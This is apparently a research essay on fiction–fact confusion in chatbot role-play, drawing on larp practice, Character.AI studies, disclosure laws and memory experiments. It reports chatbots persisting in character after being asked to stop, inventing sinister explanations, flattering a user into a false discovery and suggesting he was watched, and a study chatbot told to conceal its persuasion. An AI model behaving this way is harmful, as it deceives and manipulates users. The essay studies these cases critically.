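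An interviewer should be able to distinguish the two errors by showing users statements from their own chats and asking who first wrote each one, whether it was part of the story, and whether it is true. Someone who says "ChatGPT told me that when I asked about the history of the building" has made a source error if the log shows that the statement came from the spy story. They should give up the claim, or at least doubt it, when they see the passage. Someone who says "that was in our story, and it's true" has made a belief error, and they will learn nothing new from the log.

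The timing of the interview matters, because a person who has become convinced may reinterpret what they remember. They might decide that the spy story was never fiction, only a safe way for the chatbot to pass on the truth. They would then fail the question about the story because they already believed it. Researchers would need to ask the same questions several times, starting before anyone believed anything false. Mehta and colleagues rightly say that inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but a false belief about an attic in Trieste would be harmless and easy to correct afterwards.

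## How are fiction and fact kept apart in role-play now?

In live action role-playing, or larp, people walk around as their characters for hours or days. Someone who shouts "I need a doctor" might be a wounded spy or a player with a broken ankle, so groups agree on signals beforehand. A hand gesture or set phrase shows that someone is speaking out of character, as the player rather than the spy. In many Nordic games, anyone can shout the stop word "cut", and everyone has to stop playing. After the game, many groups hold a debriefing, where players go back to their own names and talk about what happened.

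Chats with a language model have no settled conventions for keeping fiction and fact apart. Users have improvised some, companies have written rules about when a model should leave a role, and lawmakers in New York, California and China now require reminders. But most of the required reminders are about whether the speaker is human, and a user can know that it isn't and still believe the story.

### Bleed

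Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, explain that larps have safety rules partly to protect players from "bleed". They take the term from a 2018 article by Diana Leonard and Tessa Thurman, who use it for a character's relationships and conflicts spilling over into the player's thoughts, feelings and actions. Role-players also use it for the reverse, as when a bad week at work makes someone's character short-tempered. Bleed can be pleasant, and a player may go home happy after a weekend in a loving fictional family.

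Bleed isn't one of the three mistakes a role-play user can make. A player who is still angry with the man who played her treacherous brother usually knows that the man himself betrayed nobody. The user in Trieste might feel uneasy walking past the shipping office and still know that the listening post is invented. The unease could become a problem if the user forgot where it came from and took it as a sign that something had really happened there, but that is a guess.

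Larp signals also depend on the other players. When one player shouts "cut", the others stop too, and they would find it odd if someone carried on as the spymaster a minute later. A chatbot may carry on in character after such a signal. In February 2023, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and said it loved him. He tried to change the subject, and when he eventually asked it to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake, it became businesslike at once.

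Roine and colleagues treat Roose's request for help buying a rake as the end of the episode, but Roose reports in his article that the chatbot helped and then went back to declaring its love. Roine and colleagues describe his unsettled feeling afterwards as bleed, though they can't say whether he experienced the conversation as role-play.

### How Character.AI users direct a story

On Character.AI, people create a character by writing a description, then publish the character for others to chat with. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 posts from the service's main Reddit forum from October 2022 to March 2025. They describe users as both performers, who play a part, and directors, who decide how the chatbot should play its part.

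Much of the directing involves correcting the chatbot. One user had to tell a character that an unfamiliar first name was his own. Another wrote a summary every four messages to remind a character that he wasn't supposed to be nice yet. Users also "swipe" to get a different reply, delete messages, or rewrite the chatbot's words until the story goes where they want. They presumably remember that a character is fictional while they are editing its lines.

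One user described something close to a stop word. The user explained that you can tell the bot mid-conversation to stop doing something, then go back and delete that message "to keep the story looking immersive". Deleting the out-of-character message suits the user at the time, but anyone who rereads the chat months later, including the same user, will find no sign that the story was interrupted.

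Editing causes a similar problem. If the user rewrote the spymaster's reply in week two, the transcript will show the user's words under the spymaster's name. Users who take more control of a story may therefore have a less reliable record of who wrote it.

Some posts show that people can keep in mind that a role-play is fictional and find that painful. A character told one user that he loved them and would find them in the real world, and the user was upset "because I know it's not real". Another had made a chatbot of a girlfriend who had died, and took comfort in pretending she was still there. A third person warned that the chatbot's personality would differ slightly from hers and could "eclipse" the real memories. This worry about reality monitoring is reasonable, since a close imitation of someone should be harder to separate from memories of them. Ma and colleagues counted 235 posts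 about chatbots of the dead, but nobody tested what the mourners remembered.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the posts and assigned about a fifth of them to emotional attachment. The true share is probably lower, because in a check on 400 posts the model found emotional outcomes in 74, while the researchers found them in only 33.

For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular Character.AI chatbots and 1,000 random ones, along with 2,078 Reddit posts, to see what people set out to play. Characters from existing games, series or other fictional worlds appeared in 39% of the popular descriptions and 57% of the random ones. Such a character's name works a bit like a genre label, since someone who opens a chat with a sorcerer from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* already knows that sorcerers are made up.

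Other descriptions give users less help in telling fiction from fact. A fifth of the popular ones are set in a school or another educational setting, where a user can't dismiss an invented detail as impossible. One description, which had received about 25 million messages, makes the real K-pop singer Jungkook a chief executive and the user his assistant. A fan would know that he isn't a chief executive, but would find it harder to recognise an invented remark about his childhood as fiction later.

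Kieserman and colleagues found that 63% of the popular descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user, often within a narrow plot, such as a debt to a mafia boss. They argue that many users want an intimate story rather than a lasting artificial partner. But they read only the descriptions, so they can't say how the chats went or whether users who began with a narrow plot kept talking to the same character long afterward.

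Both studies suggest that many users know they are playing. But people who trade tips about swiping and filters are unusually likely to think of a character as software. Someone who had come to believe the story might not post in those discussions, or might describe the story as something that really happened. A user who knows that the spymaster is a bot may also still believe what it said about the attic, and neither study examined this.

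### Fiction without a cover

Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots tell stories without the markers that surround other fiction, such as a novel's cover or a darkened theatre. They add that a chatbot has a reputation as a helpful tool, and that its user has no fellow readers to discuss the story with afterwards.

They call the chatbot's way of telling a story "affirmative narration". Improvising actors follow a rule of "yes, and", accepting what a partner offers and adding to it, but they also create tension by resisting one another. On this account, chatbots follow a rule of "yes, and yes". They confirm what the user offers and fit it into a familiar plot, such as that of the lone inventor or the machine that falls in love, with the user in a leading part.

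Their examples show how such a plot can make a doubt part of the story. When Roose asked who had trained the Bing chatbot, it named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names in textbook examples. He remarked that he couldn't find them on the companies' websites. This should have exposed the invention, but the chatbot made the plot more sinister by replying that these were false names its trainers used because they didn't want it to know too much.

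The same thing happened more slowly to Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe over three weeks in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT compared him to Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When he wanted a real application, it told him their method could break standard encryption and that he had to warn people. The agencies he warned didn't respond, and ChatGPT suggested one was probably watching him. He finally asked Gemini, which hadn't taken part in the story, and it described the discovery as a convincing but false narrative.

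Brooks hadn't agreed to take part in a fiction, and Roine and colleagues acknowledge that most of the users they discuss did not experience their chats as role-play. The cases are therefore limited evidence about people who did. The lack of anything like a book's cover to mark the fiction is also more serious for users who never chose to enter a story, because they can't return to the point where they entered it.

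Their explanation is less convincing than their description. They attribute the plots to training that aims to keep users engaged, but a close reading of transcripts can't show why a model wrote something, and many of these transcripts are excerpts chosen by journalists or lawyers. A model that continues the text so far and tends to agree with the user would produce much the same plots without being trained to keep users engaged.

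"Yes, and yes" is also a poor description of Character.AI. One user in Ma and colleagues' study produced a DNA test proving their innocence, but the interrogator character remained suspicious. Another complained that a short character kept towering over them. In both cases the chatbot didn't go along with the user's story, though only by accident, and the user found it irritating.

A cover may also do less to keep fiction and fact apart than Roine and colleagues suppose, since labelling a story as fiction made no detectable difference to readers' beliefs in Green and Brock's experiments.

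### Company rules

The documents that set out how Claude and ChatGPT should behave, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, both allow role-play. Under the constitution published in January 2026, role-play that a user has set up isn't lying, because the honesty rules cover only sincere statements. A company that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

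That rule addresses the mistake about the speaker, but Jonathan Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were role-playing. A question like his falls under the constitution's general duty to be honest in sincere statements. But sincerity is hard to recognise, as it was for the researchers who labelled the 19 users' chat logs.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec deals more directly with unclear cases. If a user asks to imagine being on Mars, the model may say that the sky is red. If it isn't clear whether a conversation is make-believe, the model should generally treat it as taking place in the real world. It should also break character when the role-play seems to be harming the user. These defaults are sensible, but they require the model to detect that the situation has become unclear, and some models get worse at this as a chat gets longer.

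Character.AI went further in 2024, when it revised the notice in its chats to tell users both that the character is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. The second half is a genuine frame reminder, but a very blunt one. If the spymaster gives the right year for the end of the Allied occupation of Trieste, the notice applies to that too. Following it literally would shift a user's criterion toward calling statements fiction, without changing their ability to tell fact from fiction (their discriminability).

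Character.AI also changed its rules for minors. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November but keep other features for them. Kieserman and colleagues write that the company announced it intended to ban under-18s from the platform entirely, which is broader than what it announced.

### What the laws require

New York requires the operator of an AI companion to notify users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule applies to adults as well as children.

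Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes a longer New York notice, which would add that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions. The section of the law itself doesn't require this addition. A sentence about emotions would at least challenge a user's belief that the software loved them, which "You are not communicating with a human" does not do.

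California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies the same three-hour rule only to users whom the operator knows to be minors (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and the law sets no interval for repeating it. Descriptions of the law often omit the limit to minors. An earlier version did require a notice at the start and every three hours for users of any age, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

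China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | Required content |
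|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user | At the start, then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
| California, general | Users of a chatbot that could pass for human | No set interval | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| California, minors | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human |
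| China, general | Every user | No set interval | The user is dealing with an AI service, not a person |
| China, long use | Every user | After every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to the time |
| China, dependence | Users who show signs of dependence or addiction | When the provider notices the signs | An AI service generated the content |
| China, minor mode | Minors | "Periodically" | A reminder of "reality", which the rules don't define |

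Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence. In the full text of the rules, the reminder appears in a separate sentence without that condition.

The lawmakers were mostly worried about attachment. Assembly member Alex Bores, quoted on the New York law in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argued that people start treating an AI as human even though they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly traces the Chinese draft to concerns about addiction, dependence and influence on users' behaviour. These aims are reasonable, but a notice could serve them without reducing confusion between fiction and fact. Ten hours of continuous chat would bring four notices under New York's rule,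 and someone in Micky Small's position could agree with all of them and still expect to meet a soulmate at the beach.

The legal definitions also depend on whether a service offers companionship, not on whether it involves fiction. China's rules exempt work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Someone who writes a spy story with a work assistant might therefore get none of these reminders, however long the story becomes.

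California's SB 243 exempts a chatbot inside a video game if it only gives replies about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on other subjects unrelated to the game. A spymaster character that could talk only about the game would qualify, but not if it also looked up ferry times. Whether or not the drafters intended it, the exemption separates role-play that is confined to the game from role-play that is mixed with other conversation.

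China's rules require something close to a stop word. If a user asks to leave by typing a keyword, speaking or using an on-screen control, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. But this ends the whole session. In larp, a player can speak out of character to ask a real question and then return to the game, and none of the three laws requires a chatbot to offer that.

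### Which cue corrects which mistake?

These signals, rules and notices include six kinds of cue. The table shows which of the three mistakes each cue could correct if the user read and believed it.

| Cue | Example in the Trieste story | Who produced the idea | Fiction or fact | What the speaker is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | "You are talking to an AI" | No | No | Partly |
| Frame reminder | "We invented the listening post for this story" | No | Yes | No |
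| Provenance mark, a label showing who wrote what | "The chatbot first mentioned the attic on 3 May" | Yes | No | No |
| Break prompt | "You have been chatting for two hours" | No | No | No |
| Stepping out of character | The chatbot drops the spymaster's voice and answers a question about the building plainly | No | Yes, if it identifies what is invented | Partly |
| Debriefing | The user goes through the finished story and sorts real details from invented ones | Yes, with a reliable log | Yes | Possibly |

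AI disclosure only partly corrects mistaken beliefs about the speaker. A notice can correct a user who thinks a person is typing, but not one who thinks the software is conscious. Stepping out of character has a similar limit, because the user may think the same conscious being is still speaking in a different mood.

A provenance mark shows who came up with an idea, which is what participants in word-list experiments have to remember. An ordinary chat already has a crude version because it labels each turn, but the labels don't track an idea from one turn to the next. China's pop-up for dependent users identifies the content as AI-generated, but it wouldn't show whether the user or the chatbot had thought of the attic. It also wouldn't show whether a sentence is true, since an AI can generate a true sentence as easily as a false one.

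A break prompt corrects nothing directly, though it may give the user time to think or to talk to someone else.

Neither New York nor California requires a frame reminder. China's "reality" reminder for minors comes closest, but providers could interpret it as requiring them to tell children that the story is invented, that the character isn't a person, or that they should go outside. Of the notices described here, only Character.AI's explicitly tells users to treat what they read as fiction, and none of the three laws requires the company to include that sentence.

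The required reminders also appear mostly at set intervals, whereas people are more likely to confuse story and fact at particular moments. The user in Trieste might ask the spymaster about the attic and then, two minutes later, ask the same chatbot what to see on the waterfront. A frame reminder would be useful between those questions, but a timed one might not appear until three hours later. Gander and colleagues' theory suggests that another good moment is when the attic first enters the story, because that is when people connect a detail with the idea of fiction.

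Debriefing could correct more mistakes than any other single cue, but none of the three laws requires it. Roine and colleagues suggest that Reddit forums about AI relationships might serve this purpose, particularly those with rules stating that companions are software and not sentient. Such rules again address the mistake about the speaker. Forum members also didn't take part in the story. Larp players can debrief one another because they all saw the king die in the game and know that the person who played him is alive. In a chat, the only other participant is the program that helped to invent the attic, so the user would need to check the log against an outside source, such as a history of Trieste.

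## Do reminders help?

If the chatbot had told the user in Trieste during those weeks that the listening post was made up, would the user still have described it to a friend as local history? No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people in companion or role-play chats to get reminders or not. The nearest experiments tested political chatbots, stories containing false facts, and eyewitness memory. They suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI changes very little. Warnings about false content can have more effect, mostly when they identify the specific false detail, but even then some people go on believing it.

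### Telling people it's a machine

New York and California now require notices reminding people that a chatbot isn't human. The laws are based on the assumption that these reminders will make people less attached to it. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper about the notices in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Studies mentioned in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they already know the chatbot isn't human. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found the same in 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, where knowing that the AI was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or distress.

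Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think a notice could make things worse. People often confide in a chatbot because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener. A notice might therefore encourage the attachment it is meant to weaken. It might also hurt users who feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human.

Their most serious worry is suicide. A lonely person whose only companion can't be reached in this reality may think about leaving this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person whose final message expressed that wish. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, adds that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether this interest led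 to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both.

The point about attachment seems right, since telling people what they already know is unlikely to change much. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the final message shows that someone wanted to join a chatbot but not that a notice gave them the idea.

There is also a little evidence against the claim that notices make people confide more. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam, even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots. The sample was tiny and nobody had time to become attached, so this hardly settles the question.

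Neither researcher wants chatbots to deceive anyone, and in WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), Laestadius says that a chatbot should never lie to a user about what it is. They object to unprompted reminders, so their objection doesn't apply to a truthful answer when a user asks whether a story is real. Because the paper is about attachment, it doesn't test whether a reminder helps people remember which details came from a story.

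One reply is that a reminder could tell deluded users something new. The attached users in these studies know they are talking to software, but someone who is losing touch with reality may not. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive chats. It also calls for chatbots to stop mirroring delusions and to direct people who show signs of psychosis to human help.

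Jonathan Gavalas and Ms. A already knew they were talking to an AI, so a notice saying so wouldn't have contradicted what they believed. Laestadius makes a related point about ordinary users, who can know that a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". However, we can't learn from people who aren't confused how a notice affects people who are.

The closest randomised test of an AI disclosure in a live chat involved politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group got no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the direction to hide its attempt to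 persuade them.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. The study was large enough to rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% correctly recalled it, so few had overlooked it. The label probably failed because it was redundant, as at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

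Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also asked the group that got no notice whether they had seen an AI label, and 29.5% said they had. This is a source error about the reminder itself, so researchers can't find out who saw a reminder just by asking people afterwards.

### Telling people something they don't know

The group that read the chatbot's instructions changed their minds half as much, by 6.3 points. They argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

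A vaguer warning can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a chat, they told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because opinions changed little even without the warning.

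People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them suspicious of everything. But the experiments didn't include chats in which the AI argued for something accurate, which would be the better test. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political opinions.

A spymaster in a story isn't campaigning for anything, and both studies measured opinions right after one short chat, but the contrast with the AI label still applies. A notice seems to work when it gives people relevant information that they don't already know or aren't thinking about. While the user in Trieste is writing the story, "this is fiction" may be as redundant as "this is an AI". Two months later, the user may have forgotten where the listening post came from, and the same notice would then be useful.

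If so, frame reminders during the role-play could have little effect, even though people need them afterwards. Gander and colleagues' theory implies that a reminder during the chat might still help people store the detail as fiction, but the political experiments can't test that.

### Warning people who are reading fiction

The experiments in *Learning errors from fiction* by Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio come closest to testing a frame reminder. A warning that the stories contained errors didn't stop readers from using those errors in a later quiz. Marsh and Fazio suspected that readers were too busy following the plot to check for errors, so they gave some people a version written for 11- and 12-year-olds. The easier text should have left more attention for checking, but these readers picked up just as many errors.

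Only the third experiment, in which readers had to press a key each time they noticed an error, reduced the number of errors they later repeated, and they still repeated some. According to Dreyer (2013), people repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't check fiction for truth on their own but can do so if prompted repeatedly.

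Prompting a user to check for errors after every sentence would ruin a spy story, and it might not help with invented details that the user can't check against memory. Marsh and Fazio's readers could catch an error because it contradicted something they had learned, such as the capital of Russia. In a story set in Trieste, hardly anyone would know enough about the city's attics to notice that a listening post in one of them is invented, so a user who checked every line would still miss it.

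Having the chatbot do the checking and mark the details that matter might increase errors. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, tested part of this idea by printing some phrases in red so that readers only had to judge whether they were correct. Readers were more likely to use an error in the later quiz if it had been red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* describes a similar result for eyewitnesses, who made more errors when the misleading account emphasised its critical details.

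Emphasis probably makes a phrase easier to remember without prompting readers to judge its accuracy. A provenance mark could have the same effect. If the chatbot underlines "listening post" and adds "introduced by the chatbot on 3 May", the user may remember the listening post better and forget the note. But the red type in the experiment didn't indicate which phrases were wrong. If a phrase were marked "invented", users wouldn't have to judge it themselves, so the experiment is a reason to test such marks rather than give up on them.

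The wording of a reminder may also matter. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports that a correction worked better when it repeated the false detail. If the same holds for role-play, "we invented the listening post" should work better than "parts of this chat are fictional". However, the people in that study had taken the false detail as true before they read the correction.

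People can still be influenced by what they saw even when they believe a warning that it was fake. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos, which used AI to make someone appear to confess to wrongdoing. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many viewers still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

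These viewers knew where the confession came from, so this looks like a belief error. They had also just read the warning. A frame reminder could fail in the same way if a user agrees that the spy story is fiction but still feels that some of it must be true.

### Warning people afterwards

Psychologists have studied late warnings mostly with eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime, read an account of it that contains false details, and then take a memory test. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which some or all participants learned just before the test that the account contained, or might contain, false details.

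The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an answer among people who read a false detail by the odds among people who didn't. A ratio of 1 means the false detail had no effect.

| Effect of reading the false detail | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| On getting the original detail wrong | 3.40 | 1.47 |
| On accepting the false detail | 4.84 | 2.10 |

Suppose 20% of people would accept a certain false detail without having read it. The odds of acceptance are then 0.25. Reading the detail multiplies those odds by 4.84, so about 55% would accept it. With a warning, about 34% would, so the warning removes more than half of the increase.

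Blank and Launay describe this as cutting the effect to 43% of its original size, which they get by dividing the second ratio by the first. That isn't quite right, because "no effect" is 1 on this scale rather than 0. On a log scale, where it is 0, warnings left 47% of the effect on accepting false details and 31% of the effect on remembering the original ones, which hardly changes the conclusion.

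The warnings barely reduced people's accuracy on details that the account hadn't misrepresented. They seem to have made people better at telling those details from the misrepresented ones, as a good frame reminder should, rather than just more suspicious.

Eyewitnesses saw the crime, so after a warning they can go back to their memory of it. The user in Trieste never saw the inside of the attic and has no true memory to go back to. A late reminder could only help the user recall that the listening post came from the story. Blank and Launay also left out research in which people partly made up the misinformation themselves, as role-players do. In most of the papers, at least some participants took the test within 15 minutes of reading the false account, a much shorter gap than two months.

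Asking people where a memory came from may help even without a warning. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson had people look at a picture and then read a misleading description of it. People who were asked only whether each item had been in the picture often accepted items from the description. People who had to say whether each item came from the picture, the description, both or neither did not show this effect. *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (Higham, Blank and Luna, 2017) cites the experiment as evidence that such tests can reduce or even remove the effect of misinformation.

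When a user who has been writing a story set in Trieste asks for sightseeing advice, a chatbot could similarly ask whether they remember the listening post from the story or from somewhere else. But the question helps only if people can still answer it correctly. Zindulka and colleagues asked participants where each idea had come from, and participants were wrong about the source of 62% of the ideas that the chatbot had come up with and they had written up themselves.

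### Which details, and when?

Higham and colleagues tested whether a late warning works better if it identifies the affected details. They showed 48 students slides of a staged murder, each followed by a written description with one false detail, such as a bungalow where the slide showed a two-storey house. Before a two-choice test, all the students read that the descriptions contained inaccuracies. Half also saw the questions about falsified details in red and the other questions in green.

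Students who got only the general warning did worse on the falsified details than on the others, while students who also had the colours did about equally well on both. With only the general warning, falsified details also made students more confident in their wrong answers, and the colours removed this effect. A second experiment, in which people had to produce the answers themselves, gave the same pattern.

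The general warning failed mostly where students hadn't noticed any contradiction. In those cases they chose the false detail more often than the true one. Higham and colleagues suggest that someone who remembers only one answer assumes the warning is about some other question. The user in Trieste would also remember only one account of the attic. A warning that "some of what you read here was fiction" would give them no reason to think of the listening post in particular.

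Other studies found no advantage for specific warnings. Blank and Launay didn't find a reliable one across the 25 papers, though very few of those papers used warnings that identified the false details. Orchinik and Rand told some people which side the model would argue for, and this reduced the change in their opinions by 3.5 points, against 3.2 for the general warning alone. But people can work out which side a chatbot is on within a message or two. Specific warnings probably help most when they give people information they couldn't have worked out themselves, such as which of 30 details is false.

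Blank and Launay found that warnings worked better when they also explained why the false details were there. Only three papers had used such explanations, and Blank was an author of two of them, so other researchers need to repeat the finding. It would be easy to write such an explanation for a role-play, for example that the chatbot added a listening post because the plot needed somewhere for the spymaster to hide.

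The difficulty is knowing what to mark. Higham and colleagues had written the false details themselves, so their red type was always right, but a chatbot would have to work out which parts of a story it had invented. If it marked the Allied occupation of Trieste as fiction, a trusting user would start to doubt something true.

The timing of a warning also matters. In eyewitness experiments, warnings given before the misleading account are usually very effective, probably because people then spot the false details as they read. In 1982, Edith Greene and colleagues found that a warning about an inexperienced police cadet's report helped if people heard it before reading the report, but not after. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) describes a study in which early warnings reduced errors even when witnesses took repeated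 memory tests. When a memory test had already made people more suggestible, a warning straight after the misleading account helped them, but one 24 hours later did not.

Yet Marsh and Fazio also warned readers of fiction in advance, and the warning had no effect. An eyewitness who has just seen a two-storey house can easily notice when a later account calls it a bungalow, while a reader of fiction has to compare the story with facts learned years ago and has little reason to do so. This suggests that a notice at the start of a role-play would do little by itself.

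### Can people train themselves to judge sources?

If reminders are unreliable, people could train their reality monitoring instead. The best-known attempt, from 2012, involved patients with schizophrenia. The psychologist Karuna Subramaniam and colleagues gave some patients about 80 hours of computer exercises over 16 weeks, while others played ordinary computer games for the same time. The exercises trained hearing, vision, memory and recognising emotions rather than reality monitoring. The trained patients still became better at telling words they had made up from words the experimenters had supplied. Their medial prefrontal cortex, the area that brain imaging links to reality monitoring, also became more active during the task.

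Only 31 patients took part, and the test used single words. Better scores on words don't necessarily mean fewer false beliefs, especially since source errors are more closely linked to hearing voices than to delusions. The exercises also took 80 hours, and few people would do that much training before a role-play.

Metacognitive training, developed by the psychologist Steffen Moritz and colleagues, deals with beliefs more directly. In group sessions, patients learn to notice when they are jumping to conclusions and to look for more evidence before deciding. A 2022 review by Danielle Penney and colleagues found that the training reduced delusions and, to a smaller extent, hallucinations. The training teaches people to question a conclusion rather than to remember where an idea came from, so it is better suited to belief errors. Micky Small did something similar on her own when she reread her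 conversations and looked for other people's accounts. But none of this research shows that training would help healthy role-players, who make fewer source errors than patients do.

### What reminders cost

People stop noticing messages they see all the time. Under New York's three-hour rule, someone who chats for ten hours a day would get 168 notices in six weeks, possibly all with the same wording. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that users may come to treat repeated AI disclaimers as background text. They may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest and trust it more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise expect that their disclosure might weaken as people get used to it. Each of their participants saw it for only one conversation, so the 50% reduction probably applies better to the first notice than to the hundredth.

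Live warnings also annoy people. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared during chats. Thirteen participants described at least one warning as false, irrelevant, overly cautious or inconsistent, and 13 found the warnings excessive, badly timed or distracting. Six people made both complaints. One participant asked for the tool to "highlight what part is a hallucination", which is close to what worked for Higham and colleagues. Warnings about flattery were less convincing to people who had deliberately come for support. Role-players are in a similar position because they have asked for the invention that a frame reminder warns them about.

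Nobody seems to have measured how much a frame reminder spoils a role-play, but a label at the start may do very little harm. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, told 1,742 people that a short story was based on either true or fictional events, and this made no difference to how they read it. *Amazing but true* reports that readers preferred stories whose style seemed fictional. It also reports signs that people rely more on factual stories to update their beliefs about the world, so labels may have some effect on belief.

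Interruptions are likely to have bigger drawbacks. The Character.AI user who deleted out-of-character messages to keep the story immersive would presumably dislike a reminder they couldn't delete. The drawbacks may be more serious for someone who relies on a chatbot for company. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that notices which make a chatbot seem mindless could reduce the benefits people get from it, and questions what repeating them achieves. Laestadius found in earlier research that some Replika users felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved in ways they didn't expect. A reminder that suddenly changes the chatbot's voice could feel similar, though those users were reacting to erratic behaviour, not reminders.

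These drawbacks affect every role-player, but reminders help only those who would otherwise have made a mistake. If 2% of role-players would come to believe something false and a reminder prevented half of those errors, 99 out of 100 people would see the reminders without benefiting. Reminders could still be worthwhile if the errors were serious, or if the reminder was a single line between the story and a question about real life. A message every few minutes would be much harder to justify.

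### A trial that would answer the question

A trial would have to use real role-play, last for weeks and test people long after the last chat. Participants could spend six weeks writing a spy story with a chatbot that also answers their factual questions. The story would be set in a city they know slightly. The researchers would invent 80 harmless details in advance and have the chatbot work a random 40 into each person's story. The other 40 would be used to measure how often people accept invented details they have never read.

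The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four groups.

| Group | What appears in the chat | What the existing evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing | Some story details will later seem true |
| AI disclosure | "You are talking to an AI" | Little or no change |
| Frame reminder | "We invented the listening post for this story" | Fewer false beliefs, if people store or recall the link to the story |
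| Provenance mark | "The chatbot first mentioned the attic on 3 May" | Better memory for who had the idea, but the mark could also make the attic more memorable |

All three messages should appear equally often and at the same points in the story, so that the AI disclosure can control for the effect of interruption. Otherwise, a frame reminder might seem to work only because it interrupted people more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is a precedent for marking individual messages. Everyone in its experiment talked to the same chatbot, but only one group saw notes on the chatbot's manipulative tactics, starting after three turns.

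Two months after the last chat, participants would judge a list of the 80 invented details and 40 true ones that had also come up in the chats, without access to their transcripts. They should judge whether every statement is true before answering any questions about sources, because Lindsay and Johnson's result suggests that asking about sources would itself make people more careful. They would then say whether each statement came from the story, a factual answer or neither, and who mentioned it first. The researchers could fit these source answers with a model like the one Zindulka and colleagues used, which separates remembering from guessing.

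The researchers would calculate d′ and a criterion for each group from its answers about truth. In the following invented results, either reminder could look like a success if the researchers counted only the errors.

| Group | True details called true | Story details called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
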